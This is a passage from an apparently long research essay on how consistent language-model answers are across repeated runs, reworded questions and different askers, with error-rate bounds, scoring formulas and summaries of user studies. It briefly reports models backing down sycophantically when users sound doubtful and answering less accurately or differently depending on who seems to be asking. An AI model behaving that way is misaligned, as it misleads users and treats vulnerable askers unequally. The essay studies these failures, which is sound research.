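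$$\text{average error rate} = \frac{d}{2} + P(\text{both answers wrong})$$

The last term contains everything the comparison misses. If everyone gets the same wrong answer, $d$ is zero and the last term is 100%, but the lower bound on the error rate is only zero.

In the previous section's example, 500 readers each had a 0.01% chance of recognizing a false answer, so together they had a 5% chance of exposing it. Here, two readers who know nothing about the subject have a 32% chance of discovering that something is wrong if they compare answers. With five such pairs, the chance that at least one pair discovers this is 85%.

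People who get contradictory answers don't learn which one is false. A model that is wrong 80% of the time produces contradictions in 32% of pairs, the same rate as a model that is wrong 20% of the time. Comparing more people's answers improves the lower bound on the number of errors but doesn't remove this ambiguity. If 80 of 100 people get a yes and 20 get a no, at least 20 answers are wrong, but 80 could be.

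Whether one person can find a contradiction also depends on what makes the answers vary. If they vary by chance, one person can find it by asking again. But if the model always gives the false answer to the 20% of askers who already believe it, and never to anyone else, a believer who asks ten times will get the same false answer ten times. Two askers picked at random would still get different answers 32% of the time, but believers who compare answers only with each other would find no contradiction.

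Some answers only appear to contradict each other. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model describes "Rodrigo" as a Manchester City footballer, an Atlético Madrid footballer and a Costa Rican actor. If all three answers describe one man's current job, at least two are false. But they could be about different men, or the two football answers could be about one player before and after a transfer.

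### How readers react to a contradiction

The bound tells us what people could work out from a contradiction. In experiments, many of them follow the wrong answer anyway.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 US adults answered eight hard factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations, and 3 of the 12 happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

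Participants followed the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself, so their accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.3%. When a wrong answer had no explanation, they followed it about 73% of the time, so the contradiction did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. The researchers did not insert the contradictions themselves, and people may have had other reasons to doubt the answers to the three questions where they occurred. None of the explanations for correct answers contradicted itself, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions also make people reject correct answers.

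*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found a similar pattern in a later experiment with Theta. Participants agreed with inconsistent responses 62% of the time, less often than with consistent ones. Those who had watched a video presenting language models as machines agreed with inconsistent responses 57% of the time.

Contradictions within one reply are among the easiest to spot, because both statements are on the same screen. Lee and colleagues tested something closer to two users comparing answers. They asked 252 people in the US and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed each person one, two or three AI-written passages. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which is correct, or Germany, and supported its answer with matching details. Participants then answered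 three questions about what they had read, including the original one.

People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI's ability 0.16 standard deviations lower than other participants did. Their raw scores on the questions were similar to other participants' scores, but were 0.13 standard deviations higher after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how many of the passages were correct. This benefit appeared with two passages but not with three.

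The people who changed their minds are more revealing. The table covers participants whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of their passages.

| Passages the person read | Switched to the answer that all or most passages gave |
|---|---|
| All wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two of three wrong | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| All right | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Two of three right | 27 of 38 (71%) |

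When the passages conflicted, people were 26 percentage points less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and 24 points less likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one. The groups were small and there was only one question, but the conflict seems to have made people follow the AI less without making them better at telling when to follow it.

Some participants explained that they chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that agreed with what they already thought. One felt confident about Germany because it came up in two of the three passages. The contradiction helped participants notice a problem, but they couldn't confirm which answer was false because they weren't allowed to search for information.

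People can do better when they are able to investigate. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. One participant, who was checking whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, noticed that ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant questioned ChatGPT for three more rounds and reached the right answer. In the larger experiment, some of Theta's answers included links to sources. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

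### Whether people look for contradictions

In these experiments, the researchers put the contradiction in front of the reader. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to go looking for it.

Cheng and colleagues built their tool, RELIC, because comparing a model's answers is hard work. They first gave five people an ordinary interface and encouraged them to check a model's claims by generating several answers. One said that comparing meant going back and forth and memorizing everything. Another said that three answers were the limit, that they would pick three at random if given ten, and that they would tend to trust the model if the first three agreed. Trusting three matching answers is a good rule when errors are random, because a model that is wrong in 20% of independent runs will be wrong three times in a row only 0.8% of the time.

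RELIC, a tool that compares answers for the user, splits an answer into separate claims, generates more answers to the same prompt, and shows how many of them support or contradict each claim. All ten people who tried it found the number of supporting answers the most useful sign of whether to believe a claim. Some used the variation to make a claim safer. When the answers disagreed about the year of an event but all put it after 2000, one participant changed "2007" to "2000s". The evidence that the tool helps comes largely from what these ten people did and said, so we can't tell from it how many more errors a typical user would catch.

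All ten also said that with an ordinary chatbot, they would never deliberately ask the same thing several times and compare the replies.

Larger studies also suggest that people rarely compare answers. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, mostly search engines and websites. Only a few mentioned comparing several AI tools. Some people may compare chatbot answers without thinking to mention it, but if this were common, more of them would probably have brought it up.

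About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or conflicts with what they already know. As Kelley and colleagues point out, people who wait for a suspicious result may miss the errors that are hardest to notice. A contradictory second answer could make them suspicious, but they would have no reason to ask for one if the first seemed right.

Saved conversations show what users do rather than what they report doing. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 368,644 user replies to chatbots' checkable claims or recommendations. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. This figure isn't directly comparable with the survey's 75%, which is a share of people rather than replies. The logs also don't show whether anyone used a search engine or asked a friend.

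The checks that Biswas and Lin could see were questions to the same chatbot, such as "Are you sure?" or "What is your source?" These are a poor substitute for a separate second answer, because the model still has its first reply in the conversation and may repeat it, while a sycophantic model may back down because the user sounds doubtful. The saved text gave users little else to check the answers against. Although 31.9% of the answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, only 1.33% contained a web address.

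Users also challenged answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most scrutinized tenth of longer conversations, they questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. If those users are habitually skeptical, an error that reaches only trusting users will be questioned far less often.

### Errors that come back every time

Even a user who asks the same question 15 times and compares the answers will miss some errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model gives a wrong answer at temperature 0 and then gives an answer with the same meaning in all 15 further samples at a higher temperature. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, using trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly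 more.

These models date from 2024, so the counts are weak evidence of how often today's models are wrong. The trend matters more, because if a better model makes fewer unstable errors but just as many stable ones, asking again will fail to reveal a larger share of its errors. For example, if a model makes ten unstable errors and five stable ones, and its successor makes two unstable and five stable, the total falls from 15 to 7, but the stable share rises from a third to more than two-thirds.

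Tan and colleagues confirmed that comparing samples fails on self-consistent errors. They scored a standard automated check by how often it rated a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing would score 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the check scored 88% on unstable errors and 46% on self-consistent ones. Across the models and question sets they tested, it never scored above about 54% on self-consistent errors.

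An error can pass this test even if some users get a different answer. If a model gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will contain it 46% of the time. Yet among 2,500 askers, about 125 would get something else, and two askers picked at random could disagree up to 9.75% of the time. The test also used only one wording for each question, and a different wording might produce a different answer. So one user who asks repeatedly may get the same wrong answer every time, while a large group of users who compare answers could find many contradictions.

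A second model is a better check. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. In the other cases, Llama might have been right, wrong in another way or unstable, but its answers would have differed from Qwen's at least sometimes. The $d/2$ bound still applies, but to the average error rate of the two models. People who want to catch stable errors would therefore do better to ask a different company's chatbot, a check that only a few of the survey respondents mentioned.

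### One wrong answer for everybody

The extreme case of a stable error is a single wrong answer that reaches every user. People who compare their answers may even become more convinced of it. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, one reason participants gave for growing more confident was that ChatGPT had given the same answer repeatedly. Because the claim kept coming up, two of RELIC's users decided that the artist Don Featherstone must have created the pink plastic flamingo. He did create it, but the same reasoning would have led them to accept a repeated falsehood.

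Without a contradiction or an outside source, most people have little to warn them that an answer is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. People answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. "Consistently wrong" here means wrong on one question after another, not giving the same answer to everybody. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust accurate assistants more than inaccurate ones. When they didn't, an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. The researchers had predicted that people would notice indirect signs of unreliability, such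 as an assistant contradicting itself, but found no evidence that people did.

The researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, so a normal chatbot might mislead fewer people. But the result suggests that laypeople who see only one side of a question cannot reliably recognize a false answer.

Comparing two hypothetical models that are wrong equally often shows the benefits and drawbacks of uniform answers. Each model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and 2,500 people ask each question. The first model answers every question wrong 20% of the time, at random. The second always answers the same 20 questions wrong and the other 80 right.

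| | Wrong at random on all 100 questions | Always wrong on 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| False answers overall | 20% | 20% |
| Pairs of askers who get contradictory answers | 32% | 0% |
| Chance that somebody recognizes a given error, if each reader has a 0.01% chance | 5% | 22% |

Uniform errors are easier to catch only when very few readers are experts and very few compare answers. If each reader had a 1% chance of spotting the error, both models would almost certainly get caught, as in the previous section's table. At 0.01%, the uniform error is more than four times as likely to be caught, because five times as many people see it. That advantage disappears once even one pair of askers compares answers to a question that the first model gets wrong at random, since that pair alone has a 32% chance of finding a contradiction.

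This comparison favors the varying model because its errors are random. If the errors went mainly to people who couldn't recognize them and who compared answers only with each other, both the 5% and the 32% would be lower.

How much harm an error does depends on what happens after someone recognizes it. If each reader has a 1% chance of recognizing a false answer, an average of 100 people will have seen it by the time someone does, whether the model gives it to everyone or to one asker in five. Someone recognizes the uniform error sooner, after about 100 askers instead of 500. But if 2,000 more people ask before the provider fixes it, the uniform error misleads nearly all of them, while the random one reaches only about 400.

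### An experiment that could settle the question

Whether uniform or varying errors are easier to find depends on how many people are experts, how many compare answers and whether they follow up on a contradiction. An experiment could give some groups uniform wrong answers and other groups varying ones, then count how many errors each group finds. None of the experiments described above does this, and neither do any of the 18 studies that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compares in a review of how people handle false AI answers. Blanchard and colleagues add that most research measures only whether people relied on an answer, so researchers have to guess whether people doubted or checked it.

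One design would put people in groups of 20 and have each member ask a chatbot the same 20 questions. That makes 400 answers per group, of which 80 would be false in every condition:

- **Uniform:** all 20 members get the same false answer to 4 of the questions.
- **Random:** for every question, 4 members picked at random get a false answer.
- **Tailored:** for every question, the false answer goes to the 4 members who knew least about the subject in an earlier test.

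In each condition, half of the groups would be able to read one another's answers and half would see only their own. Anyone could mark an answer as false, look it up and submit a correction. The researchers would record these steps separately to learn whether people missed an error or noticed it but failed to confirm it. They would also have to count the true answers that people marked as false, because the Nobel experiment suggests that contradictions can lead people to reject correct answers.

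Members of a group influence each other, so the researchers would have to analyze results by group rather than by person, which makes the study expensive. If each group produced one result, either finding the falsehood or missing it, detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70% would take about 93 groups per condition, or 1,860 people. Testing several falsehoods in each group would reduce that number.

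If groups that could not read each other's answers found a larger share of the uniform falsehoods than of the tailored ones, that would directly support the four-premise argument. If groups that could read each other's answers did equally well with both, consistency would not be necessary for finding errors, because letting people see each other's inconsistent answers would also work.

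## Measuring consistency across reworded questions

In an experiment like that, researchers would decide in advance which false answers vary and who gets them. To measure how much a real model's answers depend on wording, researchers use a paraphrase test. They choose questions, write several rewordings of each, check that the rewordings keep the meaning, and collect the model's answers. Then they decide which answers agree and summarize the results in a score. A mistake at any step can make a model look more or less consistent than it is.

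### Writing rewordings that keep the meaning

The questions need one correct answer. If two people ask for a metaphor about time and get different ones, neither has found an error. Most researchers take questions from public benchmarks, but a model may have seen the original wording in training, so a drop in accuracy after rewording could mean it had memorized the benchmark. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested 34 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects (*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, 2025). On the reworded questions, 28 models did worse and only one did better. But Faghih and colleagues found that models also often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorization cannot explain.

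Language models usually write the rewordings. Faghih and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Mini to change either a question's structure (for example, by reordering its clauses) or its tone (for example, from formal to casual). They kept a rewording only if it shared less than 80% of its words with the original, because changing only the punctuation would make the test too easy.

Each rewording then had to pass two automatic checks. GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether it asked the same thing as the original. A second model, trained to recognize when one sentence follows from another, had to find that each version implied the other. Testing both directions can catch a rewording that adds a condition, since it may imply the original but is not implied by it. People also read about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

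Even a few faulty rewordings can distort the results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, people agreed with the checks 92.4% of the time. If the other 7.6% of rewordings had changed the meaning, a set of eight would have about a 47% chance of containing at least one faulty rewording ($1 - 0.924^8$), and the model could look inconsistent for correctly answering a different question.

Faghih and colleagues tested this by adding GPT-5 as a second judge, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which the original and majority grades differed then fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but stayed near 13% for GPT-3.5. Faulty rewordings may therefore have caused a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency in the two stronger models, although the stricter filter may also have removed some valid but difficult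 rewordings.

Lunardi and colleagues had less direct evidence that their rewordings were sound. Models averaged 54% accuracy on both the first and the fifth rewording of each question, so neither set was systematically harder than the other. Equal accuracy does not show that each rewording kept the original question's meaning, and the researchers left manual checks for later work.

### Three scores for one set of answers

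Suppose that a model answers $k$ rewordings of a question, and that a share $p_a$ of its answers are answer $a$. The simplest score is the share that give the most common answer. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, call this PC@k, for "paraphrase consistency":

$$\text{PC@}k = \max_a p_a$$

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two rewordings picked at random get the same answer:

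$$\text{pairwise agreement} = \sum_a p_a^2$$

Accuracy under majority vote uses the correct answers. For $N$ questions, it is the share whose most common answer is right:

$$A_{MV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the most common answer to question } i \text{ is correct}]$$

Here is how four imaginary models score on ten rewordings of "What is the largest planet in the solar system?"

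| Model | Answers | PC@10 | Pairwise agreement | Majority vote | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 Jupiter, 4 Saturn | 60% | 52% | Right | 60% |
| B | 6 Jupiter, and one each of Saturn, Neptune, Uranus and the Sun | 60% | 40% | Right | 60% |
| C | 4 Jupiter, 6 Saturn | 60% | 52% | Wrong | 40% |
| D | 10 Saturn | 100% | 100% | Wrong | 0% |

PC@10 is the same for the first three models. Pairwise agreement is lower for B because its wrong answers also disagree with each other. A and C still get the same score, although most of A's answers are right and most of C's are wrong. Majority vote scores A higher than C, but it would score A the same as a model that answered "Jupiter" all ten times, even though someone who asks A once, in a randomly chosen wording, has a 40% chance of getting a false answer.

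(The pairwise formula allows a rewording to be paired with itself. Without those pairs, A's agreement is 21 out of 45, or 47%.)

Like comparing two askers' answers, PC@k gives a minimum error rate, which is $1 - \text{PC@}k$. This minimum is 40% for A, which equals its true error rate, and zero for D, although all of D's answers are wrong.

Real models can behave like D. Flouro and Chadwick removed about a third of the parameters of a small Qwen model and retrained it to imitate a larger one. The original model's most common answer to ten rewordings of the planet question came up only twice, but the retrained model answered six times that the largest planet is the sun. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, four of the weakest models had the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. Each question had four options, so we would expect this if those models chose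 the same option number every time.

### Separating the wording from chance

None of these scores shows whether the answers differ because of the wording or by chance. To separate the two, a tester needs the noise baseline from repeated runs of each wording. Suppose wording A gets a "yes" with probability $p$ and wording B with probability $q$. One answer to each will disagree with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

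Two answers to wording A disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two answers to wording B with probability $2q(1-q)$. The average of these is the noise baseline:

$$p(1-p) + q(1-q)$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves $p^2 + q^2 - 2pq$, which is $(p-q)^2$. In the earlier example, with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, 33 of the 42 points of disagreement are noise. If there are more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities.

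When rewording changes the chance of a "yes", disagreement rises by only the square of that change, so small effects are hard to see. A change of 5 percentage points raises disagreement by just a quarter of a percentage point. It is therefore better to run each wording many times and compare the two rates of "yes" directly. At the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 32 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.9 and 0.6.

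*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured both kinds of disagreement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of pairs of answers to the same wording and 17.2% of pairs to different wordings. Noise therefore accounted for less than two-fifths of the disagreement between wordings. By the formula above, the remaining 10.6 points imply that a typical pair of wordings differed by about 33 points (root mean square) in the chance of a right answer. Answers disagreed more often across wordings than across repeated runs of the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

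Random variation between runs can also be larger than the effect of the prompt. In a study of creative writing, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 4% of the variation in fluency and chance explained 34%, although for originality the prompt explained 36% and chance 11%. A tester who ran each prompt once could easily mistake chance for an effect of the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore treats its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper bound when it has not separated out the variation between runs.

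Another approach is to remove the noise with greedy decoding, which means running the model at temperature 0. Flouro and Chadwick consider this essential because any remaining variation should then come from the wording. In practice, some noise remains. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* found that repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

Greedy decoding can also make a test miss a large effect of wording or exaggerate a tiny one, because chatbots normally draw their answers at random. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with one word. If the chance of a "yes" is 0.9 for one wording and 0.6 for another, greedy decoding gives "yes" both times and the model looks perfectly consistent, yet 40% of the people who use the second wording would get a "no". If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, greedy decoding gives opposite answers every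 time, although users of the two wordings would get almost the same mix of answers.

A tester who can see a model's internal probabilities can compare them directly across wordings. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question can change a model's confidence even when the meaning and correct answer stay the same. Averaging over several paraphrases made the confidence estimates steadier.

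The rate at which a model's answers differ between paraphrases is a useful baseline for other tests. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that some edits to medical cases had effects larger than sampling noise but no larger than those of ordinary paraphrasing. Changing the asker's persona also rewords the prompt, so a researcher who compares the results only with sampling noise could mistake an effect of rewording for an effect of the asker's identity.

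### How often answers change

Lunardi and colleagues gave each model about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five rewordings. They kept the answer options in the same order and always took the model's most likely answer. Depending on the benchmark, the average model chose the same option for all six wordings on 70% to 85% of the questions. Rewording hardly changed the ranking of the models, so the original benchmarks were still a fair way to compare them, even though they overstated most models' accuracy.

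These percentages depend on how many rewordings the researchers used. If each rewording independently had a 5% chance of changing the answer, 23% of questions would get more than one answer with five rewordings and 40% with ten. The expected pairwise agreement between different rewordings stays the same however many there are.

The more consistent models tended to be more accurate among those with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but less accurate among the smaller ones (−0.51). High consistency is therefore a poor reason to trust a model without other evidence that it is competent.

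Faghih and colleagues let models write their answers freely instead of choosing from a list. The table shows their results for GPT-4.1, released in 2025. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems than GSM8K.

| Questions | Accuracy on original wording | Average accuracy over all wordings | Accuracy under majority vote | Questions with more than one grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
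| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 7.7% |

The three accuracy figures in each row are within about 4 points of each other, yet the grade depended on the wording for up to 30% of the questions. GPT-4.1's answers were less stable on facts than on mathematics. On GSM8K, majority vote hides most of the failures, because a few wordings can fail without changing the most common answer. Someone who asks once gets the average accuracy of 89.7%, compared with 93.6% from asking in every wording.

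Today's best models are much more capable than GPT-4.1 and probably more consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent and that reasoning at length before answering also helped, but neither eliminated the inconsistency. They used greedy decoding and did not measure a noise baseline. Greedy runs can produce some of the lowest rates they found, such as the 3.1% on GSM8K, by chance.

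Since a model can often answer a question correctly when it is worded differently, they also tried having the model write its own paraphrases before answering. On part of SimpleQA, this raised GPT-4.1's share of correct answers from 39.4% to 41.8%. Qwen3 8B's share rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but its share of false answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3% because it declined far fewer questions.

### How much of the variation comes from the scoring

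Some of the measured variation comes from the way researchers grade answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions that accompany a question, for example with numbers instead of letters for the options. One common scoring method counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what the model writes. By this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the researchers instead used an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the written answer with the correct one.

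They conclude that sensitivity to prompts may be more a product of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence is strong for overall accuracy, but individual answers still changed in their own data. They had people grade one model's answers to all 12 versions of 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 27% of the questions, the model was right on some versions and wrong on others. The figure was 12% for SimpleQA and 48% for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Rigid scoring cannot explain these changes, since people judged whether each answer was correct. Overall accuracy can stay steady despite these changes, as it did in the study by Faghih and colleagues.

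The experiment also varied the instructions more than the question, so it does not directly test what happens when users reword a question. Lunardi and colleagues kept the instructions and answer format fixed, which makes rigid scoring less likely to create differences. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues accepted a grade only if at least three of four LLM judges agreed on it.

LLM judges can be sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models which of two responses was better, using two equivalent sets of instructions. GPT-4o mini preferred the same response with both sets on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 Mini on 7 of 10. Comparing an answer with a known correct one is an easier task, and Hua and colleagues got almost the same accuracy figures from a GPT judge and a Gemini judge. But even a judge that independently misgraded only 5% of answers would give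 mixed grades to a set of 12 equivalent answers 46% of the time.

Researchers have not found a style of instructions that solves this. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts by features such as length, sentence structure and the role they assigned to the judge. No feature consistently made different judges agree more. Running the same judge more often does not help either, because extra runs average out random noise but leave the effect of the scoring method in place (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, 2026). Researchers have to score the answers in several ways and report how much the results differ.

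Open-ended questions have no correct answer to compare with, so some researchers measure how similar the responses are to each other. A program converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how closely two lists align, with 1 as the maximum. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, did this for 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8.

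A similarity score of 0.8 is weak evidence that two responses agree. It is far above the median of about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts, but responses to the same prompt can score that high even when they express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that such responses had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Similar texts can even contradict each other. "MSG is safe" and "MSG is not safe" differ by one word, so a test for factual errors has to compare what the answers assert.

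### What real users type

Researchers select rewordings that leave nothing out, but real users often omit details. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios, and let them chat freely with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

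GPT-4o answered some of the questions correctly in all 50 runs when tested on its own, but users still submitted wrong answers to these questions in more than 300 conversations. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of them, the user's first message did not closely restate the question. Users often asked something related but ambiguous, for example by leaving out information needed to solve a mathematics problem.

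A paraphrase test is right to exclude a message that omits a necessary number, because the omission changes the question. A different answer to that message is not evidence of inconsistency. But the user may believe they asked the original question, so a model can pass a strict paraphrase test and still give conflicting answers to people who think they are asking the same thing.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what care they needed. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time,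 which was worse than the control group. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information.

Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. The first participant had no way to see that someone else had received better advice. We can't tell from this one pair whether the small differences in wording mattered. If a model recommended emergency care half the time regardless of the wording, half of all such pairs would get opposite advice by chance. A researcher would have to run each message many times to find out whether the wording made a difference.

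Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and situation, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Rewordings written by a language model may be too uniform in the same way. If so, paraphrase tests that use them understate how much answers vary among real users.

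Training on real conversations makes simulated users more realistic. Chang and colleagues compared the accuracy of simulated and real users on each question in conversations with GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.41 before they trained the simulator on their participants' messages and 0.63 afterward.

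## Measuring consistency across different askers

Researchers can also use simulated users to test whether a model gives different people the same facts. In a persona test, they ask a model the same question many times, change only who seems to be asking, and compare the claims in the answers. They choose questions whose correct answer does not depend on the asker, so any contradiction between answers counts against the model. They also have to measure how much the answers vary when they repeat each version of the question unchanged.

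### Telling the model who is asking

Researchers can state an asker's identity or hint at it. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, did both with questions about health, pay and the law. To indicate that a Black man was asking, they added a memory note giving either his race and gender or the name Tyrone. In other versions, they put a real user's earlier conversation before the question, or translated the question into African American Vernacular English ("I done had unexplained weight loss for two days").

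Stating the user's identity makes it explicit, but few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. Hints are closer to real use, but they also contain other information. One of the earlier conversations was about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power, so if the next answer changes, the cause could be the user's identity or the talk about cars. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using matched conversations. In one version, each user message contains a single cue, such as a food or a hobby. The other version replaces each cue with a neutral phrase.

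The length of the conversation matters too. A single message is easy to repeat and shows what a new user would get. A long conversation gives the model more chances to pick up the asker's beliefs, but these conversations unfold differently, so researchers have to end each one with the same question.

Researchers can also choose between invented profiles and real accounts. An invented profile is easier to rerun with one detail changed, but a real account contains what the chatbot has stored about someone. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) studied how two ChatGPT features, memory and custom instructions (standing requests that a user writes), affect its responses to people of different political leanings.

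Changing one trait at a time shows which trait caused a difference, but it can miss the effect of a combination. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put short biographies in front of science exam questions. The table shows how often Claude 3 Opus answered correctly.

| Asker's country | More education | Less education |
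|---|---|---|
| United States | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| Iran | 94.8% | 69.3% |

Accuracy was 0.7 points higher for the educated Iranian than for the educated American, and 2.4 points lower for the less educated American. If these two effects simply added together, accuracy for the less educated Iranian would be 92.4%, but it was 23 points lower than that.

### Scoring each claim

Suppose a nurse and a man who distrusts vaccines both ask a chatbot what they should know about the flu shot. A tester splits the two answers into claims and marks, for every claim, whether each answer asserts it, denies it or leaves it out.

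| Claim | Answer to the nurse | Answer to the man |
|---|---|---|
| The shot cannot give you flu | Asserted | Denied |
| It can cause a sore arm | Asserted | Asserted |
| Most people need a new one every year | Asserted | Asserted |
| Protection takes about two weeks to develop | Asserted | Absent |
| It lowers the risk of severe flu | Asserted | Absent |
| A severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose is a reason not to have it | Absent | Asserted |

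Both answers address the first three claims and contradict each other on one of them, so the contradiction rate is 33%. Three of the six claims appear in only one answer, so the omission rate is 50%. The contradiction rate excludes claims that only one answer addresses, because otherwise a model could lower it by telling one person extra things.

A tester can calculate either rate without knowing whether a flu shot can cause flu (it cannot). But both rates weight every claim equally, although a missing allergy warning matters more than a missing remark about sore arms. A tester who has set a factual floor can calculate a separate omission rate for the claims in it.

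One pair of answers is not enough, because the model may leave out a claim by chance. The tester has to compare how often answers differ between askers with how often repeated answers to the same asker differ. These marks also don't record confidence, so "probably cannot" and "cannot" would both count as asserted unless the tester rates confidence separately.

### When the answer itself changes

Yes-or-no questions show contradictions most clearly, because a "yes" to one person and a "no" to another cannot both be right. Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 real conversations from 1,396 people and placed each conversation before every question. They called a question sensitive to an identity, such as being Black, if the model's answers to people with that identity differed significantly (p < 0.05) from its answers to a reference group. By this test, ethnicity and gender affected the answers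 to more than half the questions in some areas.

That figure is a count of questions, and the effect on each one could be small. With 4,000 independent yes-or-no answers from each of two groups, a difference of about 2 percentage points is statistically significant. Even if identity had no effect, about 5% of questions would pass the test by chance. In salary advice, the largest average gap was just over $400.

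Some of the shifts could still matter. When the symptoms were the same, the models were less likely to advise older people to see a doctor. They were also more likely to give older people the conservative answer to factual questions on politically charged subjects such as climate change.

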